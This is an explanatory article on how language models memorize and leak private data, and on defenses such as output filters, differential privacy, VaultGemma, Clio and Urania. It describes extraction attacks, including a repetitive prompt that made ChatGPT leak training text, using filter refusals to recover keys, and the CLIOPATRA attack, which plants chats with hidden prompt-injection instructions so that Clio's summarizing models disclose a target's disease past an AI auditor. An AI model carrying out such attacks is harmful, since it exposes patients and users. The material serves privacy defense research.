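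But some of the filtered text was still nearly identical to the original, with a change about every ten tokens. To measure how much exact matching misses, the researchers also counted near-copies (text with a BLEU score above 0.75) in the models' unfiltered output. In the worst case, including near-copies doubled the measured memorization. This figure is approximate because the researchers chose the cutoff by reading examples, and they warn that it may count too many passages or too few.

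Memorized text can get past an exact-match filter without anyone trying. Copilot produced memorized text with a misspelling or with different capitalization or spacing, and its filter let the text through. Users can also bypass the filter on purpose by asking for the text in a slightly different style. A developer can add known variations to the filter but can't anticipate every variation, and more capable models can handle more styles.

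Those results are from 2022, but tests on newer models found the same weakness. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues estimated the chance that a model reproduces the rest of a passage with at most five tokens changed. Changing two tokens in a 50-token passage gives over a trillion possible versions, so they searched only the model's most likely continuations, which makes their figures minimums. From OLMo 2, a research model with 32 billion parameters, they could extract 1.42% of a sample of Wikipedia passages exactly and 2.57% when they included near-copies. The rate for Wikipedia text written after the model's training was close to zero.

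They also tested Meta's Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*. They could extract 1,606 passages only as near-copies from the version with 70 billion parameters, compared with 76 from the version with 7 billion. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the model could not produce the exact text under the test's settings, but its chance of producing a near-copy was as high as 86%. A filter that looked for the whole passage would have had nothing to block in those cases. MemFree would do better, because a near-copy often still contains ten unchanged tokens in a row, but it would force only a few more changes to the text.

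Safeguards on commercial chatbots haven't solved the problem either. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted varying amounts of book text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, all released in 2025. This is weaker evidence about private data, because a well-known book probably appears many times in training text, while a patient's case history may appear once.

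### What a PII detector adds

Exact-match filters are poor at catching short items. A phone number is much shorter than 150 characters, and if the model puts it in a new sentence, the output may contain no run of ten matching tokens. A PII detector can catch the number in any sentence, within the limits of its recall, and doesn't require information about the number's source.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a repetitive prompt that made ChatGPT stop answering like a chatbot and sometimes print training text. They spent $200 to extract over 10,000 different passages, which they confirmed by matching them against nine terabytes of web text. Of the 15,000 attack outputs they checked for personal data, 16.9% contained memorized PII, such as the contact details in someone's email signature. In an earlier test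 without the special prompt, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's tokens belonged to copied passages. The attack worked only on that model.

The study also showed how easily a developer can underestimate memorization, because chat training had made ChatGPT's memorized text harder to extract without removing it. When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had already leaked, it completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A related OpenAI model with less chat training completed 75%.

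A PII detector can't recognize a memorized case history. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model to diagnose patients, using 10,000 records from Yale New Haven Health that still contained identifiers. When they gave the model the beginnings of these records, it reproduced 3,192 listed identifiers, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped with the original records and found 30 identifiers their detector had missed, plus 98 unlisted details they considered sensitive, such as substance use, family relationships and medications.

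Both numbers sound more alarming than they are. Of the 30 missed identifiers, 23 were the patient's sex, which Safe Harbor allows a hospital to keep. Of the 98 other details, 32 recorded only which relative had supplied the medical history, but 19 concerned drug, alcohol or similar problems.

Stopping the training earlier wouldn't have prevented this. Memorization rose sharply after three or four passes through the records, while the model's diagnoses kept improving until the seventh.

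### Models trained on patient records

The danger is greatest when the attacker already knows the patient's name. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small family practices. They left the identifiers in and chose only patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses. They then asked the model to write a note about a patient, gave it different amounts of information, and checked whether the note revealed a diagnosis. The table gives the AUC (50% is chance):

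| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Average of six diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 51% | 58% | 52.8% |
| The same, and the patient's name | 61% | 55% | 56.8% |
| The same, and some of the patient's medications | 62% | 67% | 59.3% |
| Name, birth date and details of the last appointment | 91% | 82% | 73.9% |

The appointment details were the date, the doctor's name and the practice's location, which anyone who sees a reminder email might know. With these details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's real notes, and they drew on an average of 2.8 different notes. For similar patients outside the training data, the AUC was only about 62% for abortion and 50% for HIV, so most of the leak came from memorization rather than guesses based on age or sex.

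The AUC covers only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which was about a third of them for abortion and HIV. The researchers tested the model before any chat training, and that training might have suppressed some of the copying. They say their results show that such leaks can happen but don't establish how common they are.

A PII detector would do little against this attack. The attacker supplies the name, so the reply can reveal an abortion without containing any identifiers. An exact-match filter would stop much of the copying, but it would also block a lot of harmless text. About 36% of the copied tokens came from templates, such as a standard list of symptoms the patient doesn't have, and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes. A hospital that blocked all of this text would have trouble generating an ordinary note. The filter would also miss a diagnosis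 that the model reworded.

Another test on health records found much less memorization. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model on the records of 228,508 hospital patients, with codes for each diagnosis, drug and test result. When the model predicted the next 100 codes in a record, its accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points higher for patients in the training data than for others. Given the start of a record from a patient with depression, it produced the code for depression in 16.4% of attempts for training patients and 16.8% for others.

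The team also trained a version with a random label, A or B, at the end of each patient's record. Because the labels were random, the model could recover them only by memorizing them. The AUC was 54.9% for training patients and 50.0% for others, which indicates slight memorization, but not enough to identify anyone's label reliably. A model deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients scored 100%, so the test can detect strong memorization.

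Ronaghi's model had about 180 times as many parameters as Stibbe's and learned from written notes full of copied text. The coded records also gave an attacker no name or appointment to start from. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most. According to *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, researchers haven't settled what should count as memorization in models of coded records. A hospital therefore can't assume the reassuring result applies to a model trained on its own notes.

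### Refusals that reveal the training text

An exact-match filter can itself leak information, as Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) show in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. If a filter blocks every training passage, any passage the model writes can't be one. An attacker can therefore test whether a passage was in the training data by making it so easy to produce, for example by repeating it in the prompt, that only the filter could stop the model. The researchers used Copilot's filter in a similar way to test code added to a public project over several years. With the filter on, Copilot could write all the code added after October 2021, so its training data probably ended then.

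They also recovered hundreds of private cryptographic keys from the training data of GPT-Neo models, which they had fitted with their own filter. An attacker who knows how a key file begins can guess the next token, see whether the filter blocks it, and repeat. This works even if the model hasn't memorized the key, because the filter's index contains it.

Users found ChatGPT's blocked names in much the same way, but someone could use a filter built from patients' notes to confirm whole sentences about a neighbor. The risk is lower for GitHub because its current index covers only public code, so a refusal reveals only that the code is public.

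Cleaning the training data can cause a similar leak. Developers often remove duplicates because repeated text increases memorization. An attacker who can add text to the training data could insert near-copies of a record and later test whether the model learned them. If it didn't, the developer probably removed them as duplicates, which means the original record was in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because leaving them in would expose far more.

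### Deleting one person's data can expose another's

A developer could also delete personal data from the training text and retrain the model. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tested this with email addresses. After the researchers removed some addresses and retrained the model, they could extract others that hadn't come out before. Adding more personal data also made it easier to extract addresses already in the training text. Some addresses that the researchers couldn't extract at one stage of training came out later, after the model had trained on similar ones.

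The study covered only email addresses, so the effect may be weaker or stronger for case histories. But the effect means one patient's risk can depend on what the developer does with other patients' data. If a hospital deletes one patient's notes and retrains its model, it should repeat the extraction tests for all patients whose notes remain.

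## VaultGemma: limiting memorization with differential privacy

An exact-match filter leaves memorized text in the model and tries to block it in the output. A developer can instead limit how much the model learns from any one passage. Differential privacy defines that limit precisely. Like a risk judgment, it uses probabilities, but it applies to the whole training process, so nobody has to judge each reply. Google used it to train VaultGemma, a language model that anyone can download.

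### What epsilon and delta limit

Suppose a developer could train a model twice, once with the lighthouse keeper's case report in the training text and once without it. Training involves random choices, so either run could end in many different models. Differential privacy requires both runs to have a similar chance of producing any particular kind of model. The standard definition, as Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) give it in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, is

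Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

M is the training procedure, and D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one record. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would output the name of the keeper's disease.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can affect the output. With an ε of 2, adding or removing a record can make any result at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Delta (δ) is a small extra probability on top of that limit. It has to be tiny because a program that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition.

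Ignoring δ, the same factor limits how much an observer can learn about whether the developer used a record. An observer who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the record was used has odds of 1 to 999. Studying the model can raise those odds to at most 7.4 to 999, a probability of about 0.7%. But an observer who starts at 50% could reach 88%.

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove a similar limit on extraction in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*. For secrets that are hard to guess, an attacker's chance of success is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing the secret without the record. At an ε of 2, the chance of extracting a random ten-digit phone number rises from 1 in 10 billion to at most 7.4 in 10 billion. If a neighbor would guess a diagnosis 10% of the time, an attacker's chance could be as high as 74%. At this ε, a secret needs about 740 equally likely values to keep a single guess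 below a 1% chance of success. Phone numbers easily meet this condition, but many diagnoses, towns and occupations don't.

### How private training works

In ordinary training, the developer feeds the model a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. DP-SGD, the usual private method, also shrinks any example's change that exceeds a set size, adds random noise to the total, and tracks the combined privacy loss from all the updates.

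Suppose, using made-up figures, that 1,000 ordinary texts each push a single weight up by 0.1, and the keeper's case report would push it up by 30. If each text's push is limited to 1, the total is 101 instead of 130. The developer then adds noise that typically shifts the total by about 0.6. The shared pattern, which accounts for 100 of the total, survives almost unchanged, but an observer who sees 100.6 can't tell whether the keeper's report contributed.

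The noise in one update only partly hides a person's data, and random sampling provides much of the remaining protection. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), Google made 100,000 updates and drew about 518,000 text sequences at random for each. The training text had 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so a typical sequence contributed to about four updates, and an observer doesn't know which ones.

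*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that processing after training can't weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the private data again. Users can therefore ask the finished model any number of questions, from any number of accounts, without using up more of the privacy budget. Neither rule lists nor risk judgments applied one reply at a time offer this guarantee.

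### What Google promised and measured

VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Google states an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 in 10 billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. In the blog post *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact." This claim is stronger than the formal guarantee, which allows one sequence to make a result about 7.4 times as likely.

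Google ran the usual 50-token extraction test on VaultGemma with about 1 million samples of the training text. The model produced no exact copies and no near-copies with up to 10% of the text changed, while every ordinary Gemma model produced some.

The protection cost a lot of ability:

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
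| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google compares VaultGemma to models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of the gap with Gemma 3, which also has a newer design. But a large loss on trivia is expected, because training that limits memorization of rare details also makes rare facts harder to learn.

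Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examined this cost in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They had models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even after 900 repetitions. This is a problem for a medical assistant, because the right drug dose for stiff person syndrome may be almost as rare in the training text as the keeper's case report. The private models also tended to state something false rather than omit the fact.

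### Private fine-tuning in 2026

VaultGemma still appears to be the largest openly available model trained privately from the start. Work in 2026 has focused on fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller dataset. Ramesh and colleagues privately fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters but was not originally trained privately. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues at Meta (2026) reduced the memory and computing needed to fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*. In the talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Google's Sinha (2026) presented a way for companies to fine-tune Gemma models on their own data.

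A hospital would probably use this method on its notes. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested how well it works. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, repeating each item between 1 and 50 times. They gave each model the text that came before an item and checked whether the model produced the item.

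With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B leaked 64% of the items that appeared ten times, and Gemma 2 2B leaked 88%. With private fine-tuning at an ε of 5, the four models leaked nothing in 9,600 tests, even for items that appeared 50 times. Limiting each example's effect without adding noise was unreliable, and for Gemma 3 1B it raised the share of 50-copy items that leaked from 62% to 83%.

After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma, one of the four models, revealed 46% of the items that appeared 50 times, so Google's private training won't protect a hospital's notes unless the hospital also fine-tunes privately. But private fine-tuning reduced accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma 2 2B and from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama. VaultGemma's accuracy fell to 32.4%, about what random guessing among three possible answers would achieve.

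### What the guarantee leaves out

Repeated text gets less protection because the guarantee applies to each copy as a separate record, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. By the simplest rule, seven copies multiply ε by seven, to 14, which makes e^ε about 1.2 million. Che and colleagues show that this rule overstates how much the copies can increase memorization, but the protection still weakens with each copy.

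In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts, VaultGemma completed 9.8%. Part of the difference between the models may come from Gemma 2 2B's larger size. Google's result of zero is consistent with these findings because a random sample of web text consists mostly of passages that appear once, which models seldom memorize anyway.

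Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "You can reach Mark at phone number:". Two replies contained details of real people that the researchers could confirm online. They don't count this as proof of memorization because they couldn't check the training text.

Passages repeated at least five times in the Pile leaked from VaultGemma, while Noor's phone numbers stayed hidden after 50 repetitions. One possible reason is that some of those passages appear on thousands of web pages. The two teams also tested different kinds of text and training. Noor's result is encouraging, but the formula gives almost no guarantee for 50 copies, so another attack might succeed.

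Protecting a sequence is also different from protecting a person. A sequence of 1,024 tokens is about two pages, and a patient's chart may fill 40 sequences. Sinha and McKenna say that per-user protection would be better where a developer can tell which data belongs to which user. Even then, some records belong to several people. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) left received and forwarded emails out of a test with per-user protection because they have more than one author. A hospital would face the same difficulty with a note about a mother and her newborn.

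Private training doesn't protect a chart or anything else that reaches the assistant later through the prompt. A developer can add noise to the search that selects documents, but this can make the search useless. In *ScoreShield* (2026), a Gemma model answered about 46% of questions correctly without any documents, 55% with an ordinary search, and 39% with a private search at an ε of 1. Accuracy recovered to 52–55% at an ε of 100, where the privacy guarantee is practically meaningless.

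By design, the guarantee also allows a model to draw conclusions from general patterns. A model can learn from thousands of medical texts which symptoms and drugs go with stiff person syndrome. If a neighbor then describes the keeper's walk and his prescriptions, the model may name the disease. Differential privacy doesn't count this as a leak, because the model could do the same even if his records had never been in the training text, though the keeper might well consider it one.

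### Adding the guarantee to each reply

Some methods protect the output instead of the model. In a typical design, the developer divides the private records among several models, each of which predicts the next token. Software combines the predictions and adds random noise, which limits how much any single record can change the choice. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* by Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) at Google describes a version that puts private records in the prompt, where private training would not protect them. Google's method could produce thousands of useful examples, compared with fewer than ten for earlier methods of this kind.

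The drawback is that every token uses up some of the allowance, as *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Suppose each token uses an ε of 0.001 and these amounts add up. A hospital with a total limit of 2 could release 2,000 tokens, or ten replies of 200 tokens. More careful accounting allows more tokens, but a busy website would still run out.

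A hospital could make its allowance last longer by relying less on the private records, but it would then benefit less from them. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) found that an existing method, PMixED, kept only 1% to 3% of the improvement from private data when it had to cover a million tokens. An assistant sending 10,000 replies of 200 tokens a day would reach that total in half a day.

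Their own method kept 98% of its improvement over the same number of tokens. It adds noise only when the models disagree, and it offers a different guarantee, which limits how well an attacker can infer which records the developer used. But that guarantee would do little to protect a patient whose diagnosis appears in an output. In one test, the system printed a planted secret that its models had memorized, even though an attacker could learn almost nothing about whether the secret was in the chosen training data.

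### Who decides what epsilon is acceptable

Critics can object that ε is just another judgment, because no agreed standard says how large it may be. *DP-OPD* (2026) calls an ε of 2 a strong level of privacy and cites standard practice, while other researchers use much higher values:

| ε | Largest increase in the odds | A suspicion of 1 in 1,000 can become | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.7% | Google, for VaultGemma |
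| 5 | 148 times | 13% | Noor and colleagues |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 75% | Ramesh and colleagues |
| 16 | 8.9 million times | 99.99% | Ramesh and colleagues |

Experiments don't settle the choice of ε. Noor and colleagues also tried values of 3 and 8, and their attacks failed about equally at every setting. A developer could cite this as a reason to choose 8, which makes the model more accurate. But the tests cover only the attacks the researchers tried, while the formula also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

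The reported ε also depends on two less visible choices. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani point out that different ways of converting the privacy cost into ε can give substantially different results for the same method. The unit of data that ε covers matters even more. If a patient's chart fills 40 sequences, an ε of 2 per sequence could mean an ε of up to 80 for the whole chart.

Still, a developer who publishes ε, δ and the unit gives critics something specific to challenge. The dispute over the Heritage data was mainly about what a neighbor would remember. With differential privacy, the developer can calculate the limit on how far the odds can rise without guessing what an attacker already knows. That knowledge affects the starting odds, but the limit is the same for a stranger, a neighbor and a future AI agent that can search every old newspaper. The limit also remains valid when a better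 attack or a new data source appears, whereas an expert's certificate may expire.

Not having to guess what the neighbor knows is an advantage over the other risk judgments, but only at a low ε. An ε of 16 allows the neighbor to become almost certain. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its notes should therefore set ε per patient, at the lowest value that keeps the model accurate enough to use.

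## Clio: lists, group sizes and an AI auditor in one system

People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and AI companies want to publish what people use chatbots for without exposing anyone. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose in 2024. It renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to the original announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). Clio turns a large sample of conversations with Claude into short descriptions of common topics. It combines a rule list, a statistical limit and an AI model's judgment, so attacks on it help show whether several imperfect checks can together provide reliable protection.

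### How Clio summarizes private chats

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with five main stages:

| Stage | What Clio does | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | A small model describes each chat in one or two sentences, leaving out PII and proper nouns | Rule list |
| Group | Software puts chats with similar descriptions together | None |
| Drop | Software discards groups with too few chats or too few accounts | Statistical limit |
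| Summarize | A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each group and writes a title and summary | Rule list |
| Audit | Another model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, and Clio removes those with low grades | Judgment |

In the first stage, the language model itself detects private information. Its instructions name a few categories, such as locations and phone numbers, and end with "and so on", so the model has to decide what else counts. Tamkin and colleagues say the summarizing model is also instructed to omit private information, but the prompt they published for that stage doesn't mention privacy and encourages the model to be specific about sensitive topics.

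The minimum group size resembles k-anonymity and the minimum cell counts in research environments. It can protect people whose identifying details aren't on any list. If the lighthouse keeper asks Claude how to live with stiff person syndrome, Clio will probably group his chat with others about rare neurological disorders. The summary should describe what the chats have in common, which doesn't include his old job.

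The auditor's scale is based on how many people a summary could describe. A summary that could identify an individual gets a 1, one that could identify a particular organization or community gets a 2, and one that narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people gets a 3, the lowest acceptable grade. The model judges this by reading the summary, without counting anyone.

Tamkin and colleagues relied on layers because they found it hard to apply a formal guarantee such as differential privacy to detailed text. The argument for layers is that a private detail has to get past all of them. Suppose the first model misses 10% of private details, the summarizing model repeats 10% of those, and the auditor misses 10% of what is left. If the errors are independent, one detail in 1,000 gets through.

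Anthropic's own tests were encouraging. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the original chats scored 1 or 2 for privacy, compared with 1.5% of the first-stage descriptions, and no final summary scored below 4. But an AI auditor assigned these scores too, so the test would have missed any kind of leak the auditor doesn't recognize. The team checked the auditor on 1,237 examples, and it was right 98% of the time. They had made the unsafe examples by inserting invented private details into safe summaries, and hadn't designed them to fool the auditor.

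### An attacker who fills the group

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what happens when someone tries to fool the whole system. They first posted the work in March 2026, and it will appear at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 real chats from a public collection called WildChat and added invented medical chats as targets. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom, had a list of 47 possible diseases, and could add chats to the pool. The attacker planted chats similar enough to the target's to be placed in the same group, with hidden instructions to reveal private details in the summary.

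The result depended heavily on which models ran Clio. With Qwen models, the attacker named a disease for 65% of the targets and was correct for 98.4% of those. With Claude models, the attacker named a disease for only 17% of the targets but was correct every time. A baseline language model that saw no summaries and guessed from age, sex and symptom was right for 22% of all targets, and for less than a quarter of the 17% that the attacker answered with Claude models. So the attack's main advantage with Claude models was that the attacker knew which answers to trust.

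A minimum group size can't prevent this. A group of 50 protects the target only if the attacker can't tell the other 49 chats from the target's. If the attacker wrote all 49, the group contains one real person, and any disease in the summary must be that person's. The minimum even helps the attacker, because Clio drops the 49 planted chats when the target's chat lands in another group, so the attacker rarely sees a misleading summary. Clio also sets a minimum number of accounts, but the attacker can meet it by using more accounts. Hospital admission tables are much safer from this attack because few people could get 49 accomplices admitted.

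### Why the auditor missed it

Annamalai and colleagues gave the auditor 163 summaries from which the attacker had correctly extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave 57.7% the top grade. Using a newer Claude model as the auditor made no difference. The auditor's stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names or locations, that age and sex are common details, and that the symptoms were generic.

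That reasoning is sound when the reader is a stranger, since thousands of people could fit a summary about a 47-year-old man with a history of lung cancer. But the attacker already knows whose chat it is and wants to learn only the disease. The auditor has no information about what the attacker knows or who wrote the other chats in the group. Although its scale rates risk, in practice it mostly checked for the same kinds of identifiers as the first stage.

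The layers therefore tended to miss the same kind of detail. Even without an attack, the small Claude model left the disease in 49% of the first-stage descriptions. It had instructions to remove names and phone numbers, but nobody had told it to remove diseases. The one-in-1,000 figure above doesn't apply when every layer overlooks the same kind of detail, or when an attacker designs one message to get past all of them. Layers still help against ordinary mistakes, such as a name the first model happens to miss.

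In a smaller test with Claude models, the attacker also recovered secret software keys from 56 of 100 coding chats. These chats were unusually easy targets because they included an instruction to reproduce the key exactly.

A larger pool made the attack much harder, because the planted chats were less likely to end up in the target's group. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets whose disease the attacker extracted fell as follows:

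| Chats in the pool | Diseases extracted |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

All the answers were still correct. Annamalai and colleagues consider even 2% a serious breach, because a privacy system is supposed to protect everyone. Anthropic's published studies have used about 250,000 conversations or more, so the rate in those studies would presumably be even lower.

### Anthropic's response and the outside audit

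Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic before publishing it. They write that Anthropic responded promptly, questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice, and acknowledged the general risk. Anthropic was considering better filters for sensitive content at the extraction and summary stages, and limits on who could use Clio.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot that gave outsiders more access. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. They received only the summaries and counts, which Anthropic also published.

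Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that staff read every summary before sharing it. Anthropic also gave the summaries to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users, without success. They linked one group of chats to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

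Anthropic modeled its attacker on the ICO's motivated intruder and assumed the intruder has the most capable AI models available. It judged an attack using planted chats possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker wouldn't know the research question or the sampling dates in advance, and the planted chats would have to be randomly sampled, sorted into the right group, and passed by automated and human review. Anthropic separately considered a malicious researcher. Researchers can't see chats or run the system, and Anthropic reviews their study designs.

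Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack, because neither it nor Anthropic's report considered someone who both knows the question before the system runs and can plant chats. A researcher who helps design a study would know the question, and could plant chats or ask an acquaintance to do so. Human review might not catch the attack either. In their tests with Claude models, the undisguised attack worked on 26% of targets, and a version disguised to produce harmless-looking summaries worked on 25%.

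The Imperial team also worked from finished summaries, so it could not plant chats. Its result is good evidence that a reader can't easily identify users from Anthropic's ordinary summaries, but it provides little evidence about planted chats.

Anthropic's strongest defense is random sampling. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would need to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the study, and the target's chat would have only a one in 1,000 chance of being included. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, the overall chance of success would be one in 50,000. Annamalai and colleagues respond that an attacker might need to plant millions of chats, but malicious users reportedly send Claude that many. The attack still seems impractical against a particular person unless that person uses Claude very often.

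Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic wrote the threat model for its own system, and Kairouz, who works at Google, helped develop a competing system, Urania.

### How Urania limits what one chat can change

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) redesigns this kind of system to provide differential privacy. It also groups similar chats, but adds random noise when choosing each group's center. It then adds noise to the group sizes and skips groups that appear too small. For a sample of chats in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords. Another model writes the summary from those keywords alone.

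Unlike a typical rule list, the keyword list specifies what may appear instead of what may not. Liu and colleagues build it from public chats or by another differentially private method, so that the list itself doesn't expose anyone.

Filling the group with other chats no longer works as it did against Clio. Suppose an attacker adds 49 chats to the lighthouse keeper's group, and only the keeper's chat counts toward "neurology". At the strictest setting Liu and colleagues tested, the noise typically changes each count by about five, so the attacker can't tell whether the true count was 1 or 0.

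The guarantee holds even if the models don't follow their instructions. A hidden instruction could make a model choose the wrong keywords for the chat that contains it, but that chat can still change only five counts by one each. The total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons used for the group centers, the group sizes and the keywords.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania whose keywords were the possible diseases, the worst case for privacy. With Claude models and an epsilon of 25, 48% of the attacker's answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. With an epsilon of 50, the figure was 65%, and with Qwen models it was 100%. Even the stricter setting, an epsilon of 25, allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 72 billion, so the formula guaranteed almost no privacy even where the noise made the attacker less accurate.

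### What the guarantee costs

Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries with those from a simplified version of Clio. The table shows the share of topics that Urania also covered, with epsilon including the amount spent on building the keyword list:

| Total epsilon | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at an epsilon of 17 to about 300 at an epsilon of 5. The summaries also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" wasn't on the keyword list.

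A language model comparing the two systems' summaries chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a model graded their summaries separately. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice the lost detail more than a model does.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps more detail when analysts know their questions in advance. SHIP sorts chats into categories relevant to those questions, then produces an artificial table with similar statistics under differential privacy. On detailed questions about WildChat, answers based on SHIP's output were right 53% to 63% of the time, compared with 6% to 7% for Urania's. The test favored SHIP because it was designed to answer such questions, while Urania is meant for exploring data without knowing what to look for.

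The noise also distorts results less in a larger pool, because the amount needed to hide one chat doesn't grow with the number of chats. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. They found roughly 800 groups and report a total epsilon of at most 0.04, which lets the odds rise by only about 4%. Random sampling probably accounts for part of the low epsilon. The noise prevented precise comparisons of the wording people used for different purposes. Although Urania provides a formal guarantee, Google also excluded groups of fewer than 50 conversations as an extra precaution.

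The guarantee applies to each conversation and, as with VaultGemma, doesn't cover everything one person contributes. Someone with 100 conversations in the study could have a total epsilon of up to 4, which allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 55. The lighthouse keeper might easily have that many conversations about his illness.

A hospital with only a few thousand chats from its website assistant would have trouble using either system to publish what visitors ask. In a system like Clio, an attacker's planted chats would be more likely to land in the same group as the target's, and Urania's noise would hide most of the topics. The hospital would do better to choose a few broad categories in advance, such as appointments, billing and symptoms, and publish a count for each with noise added.
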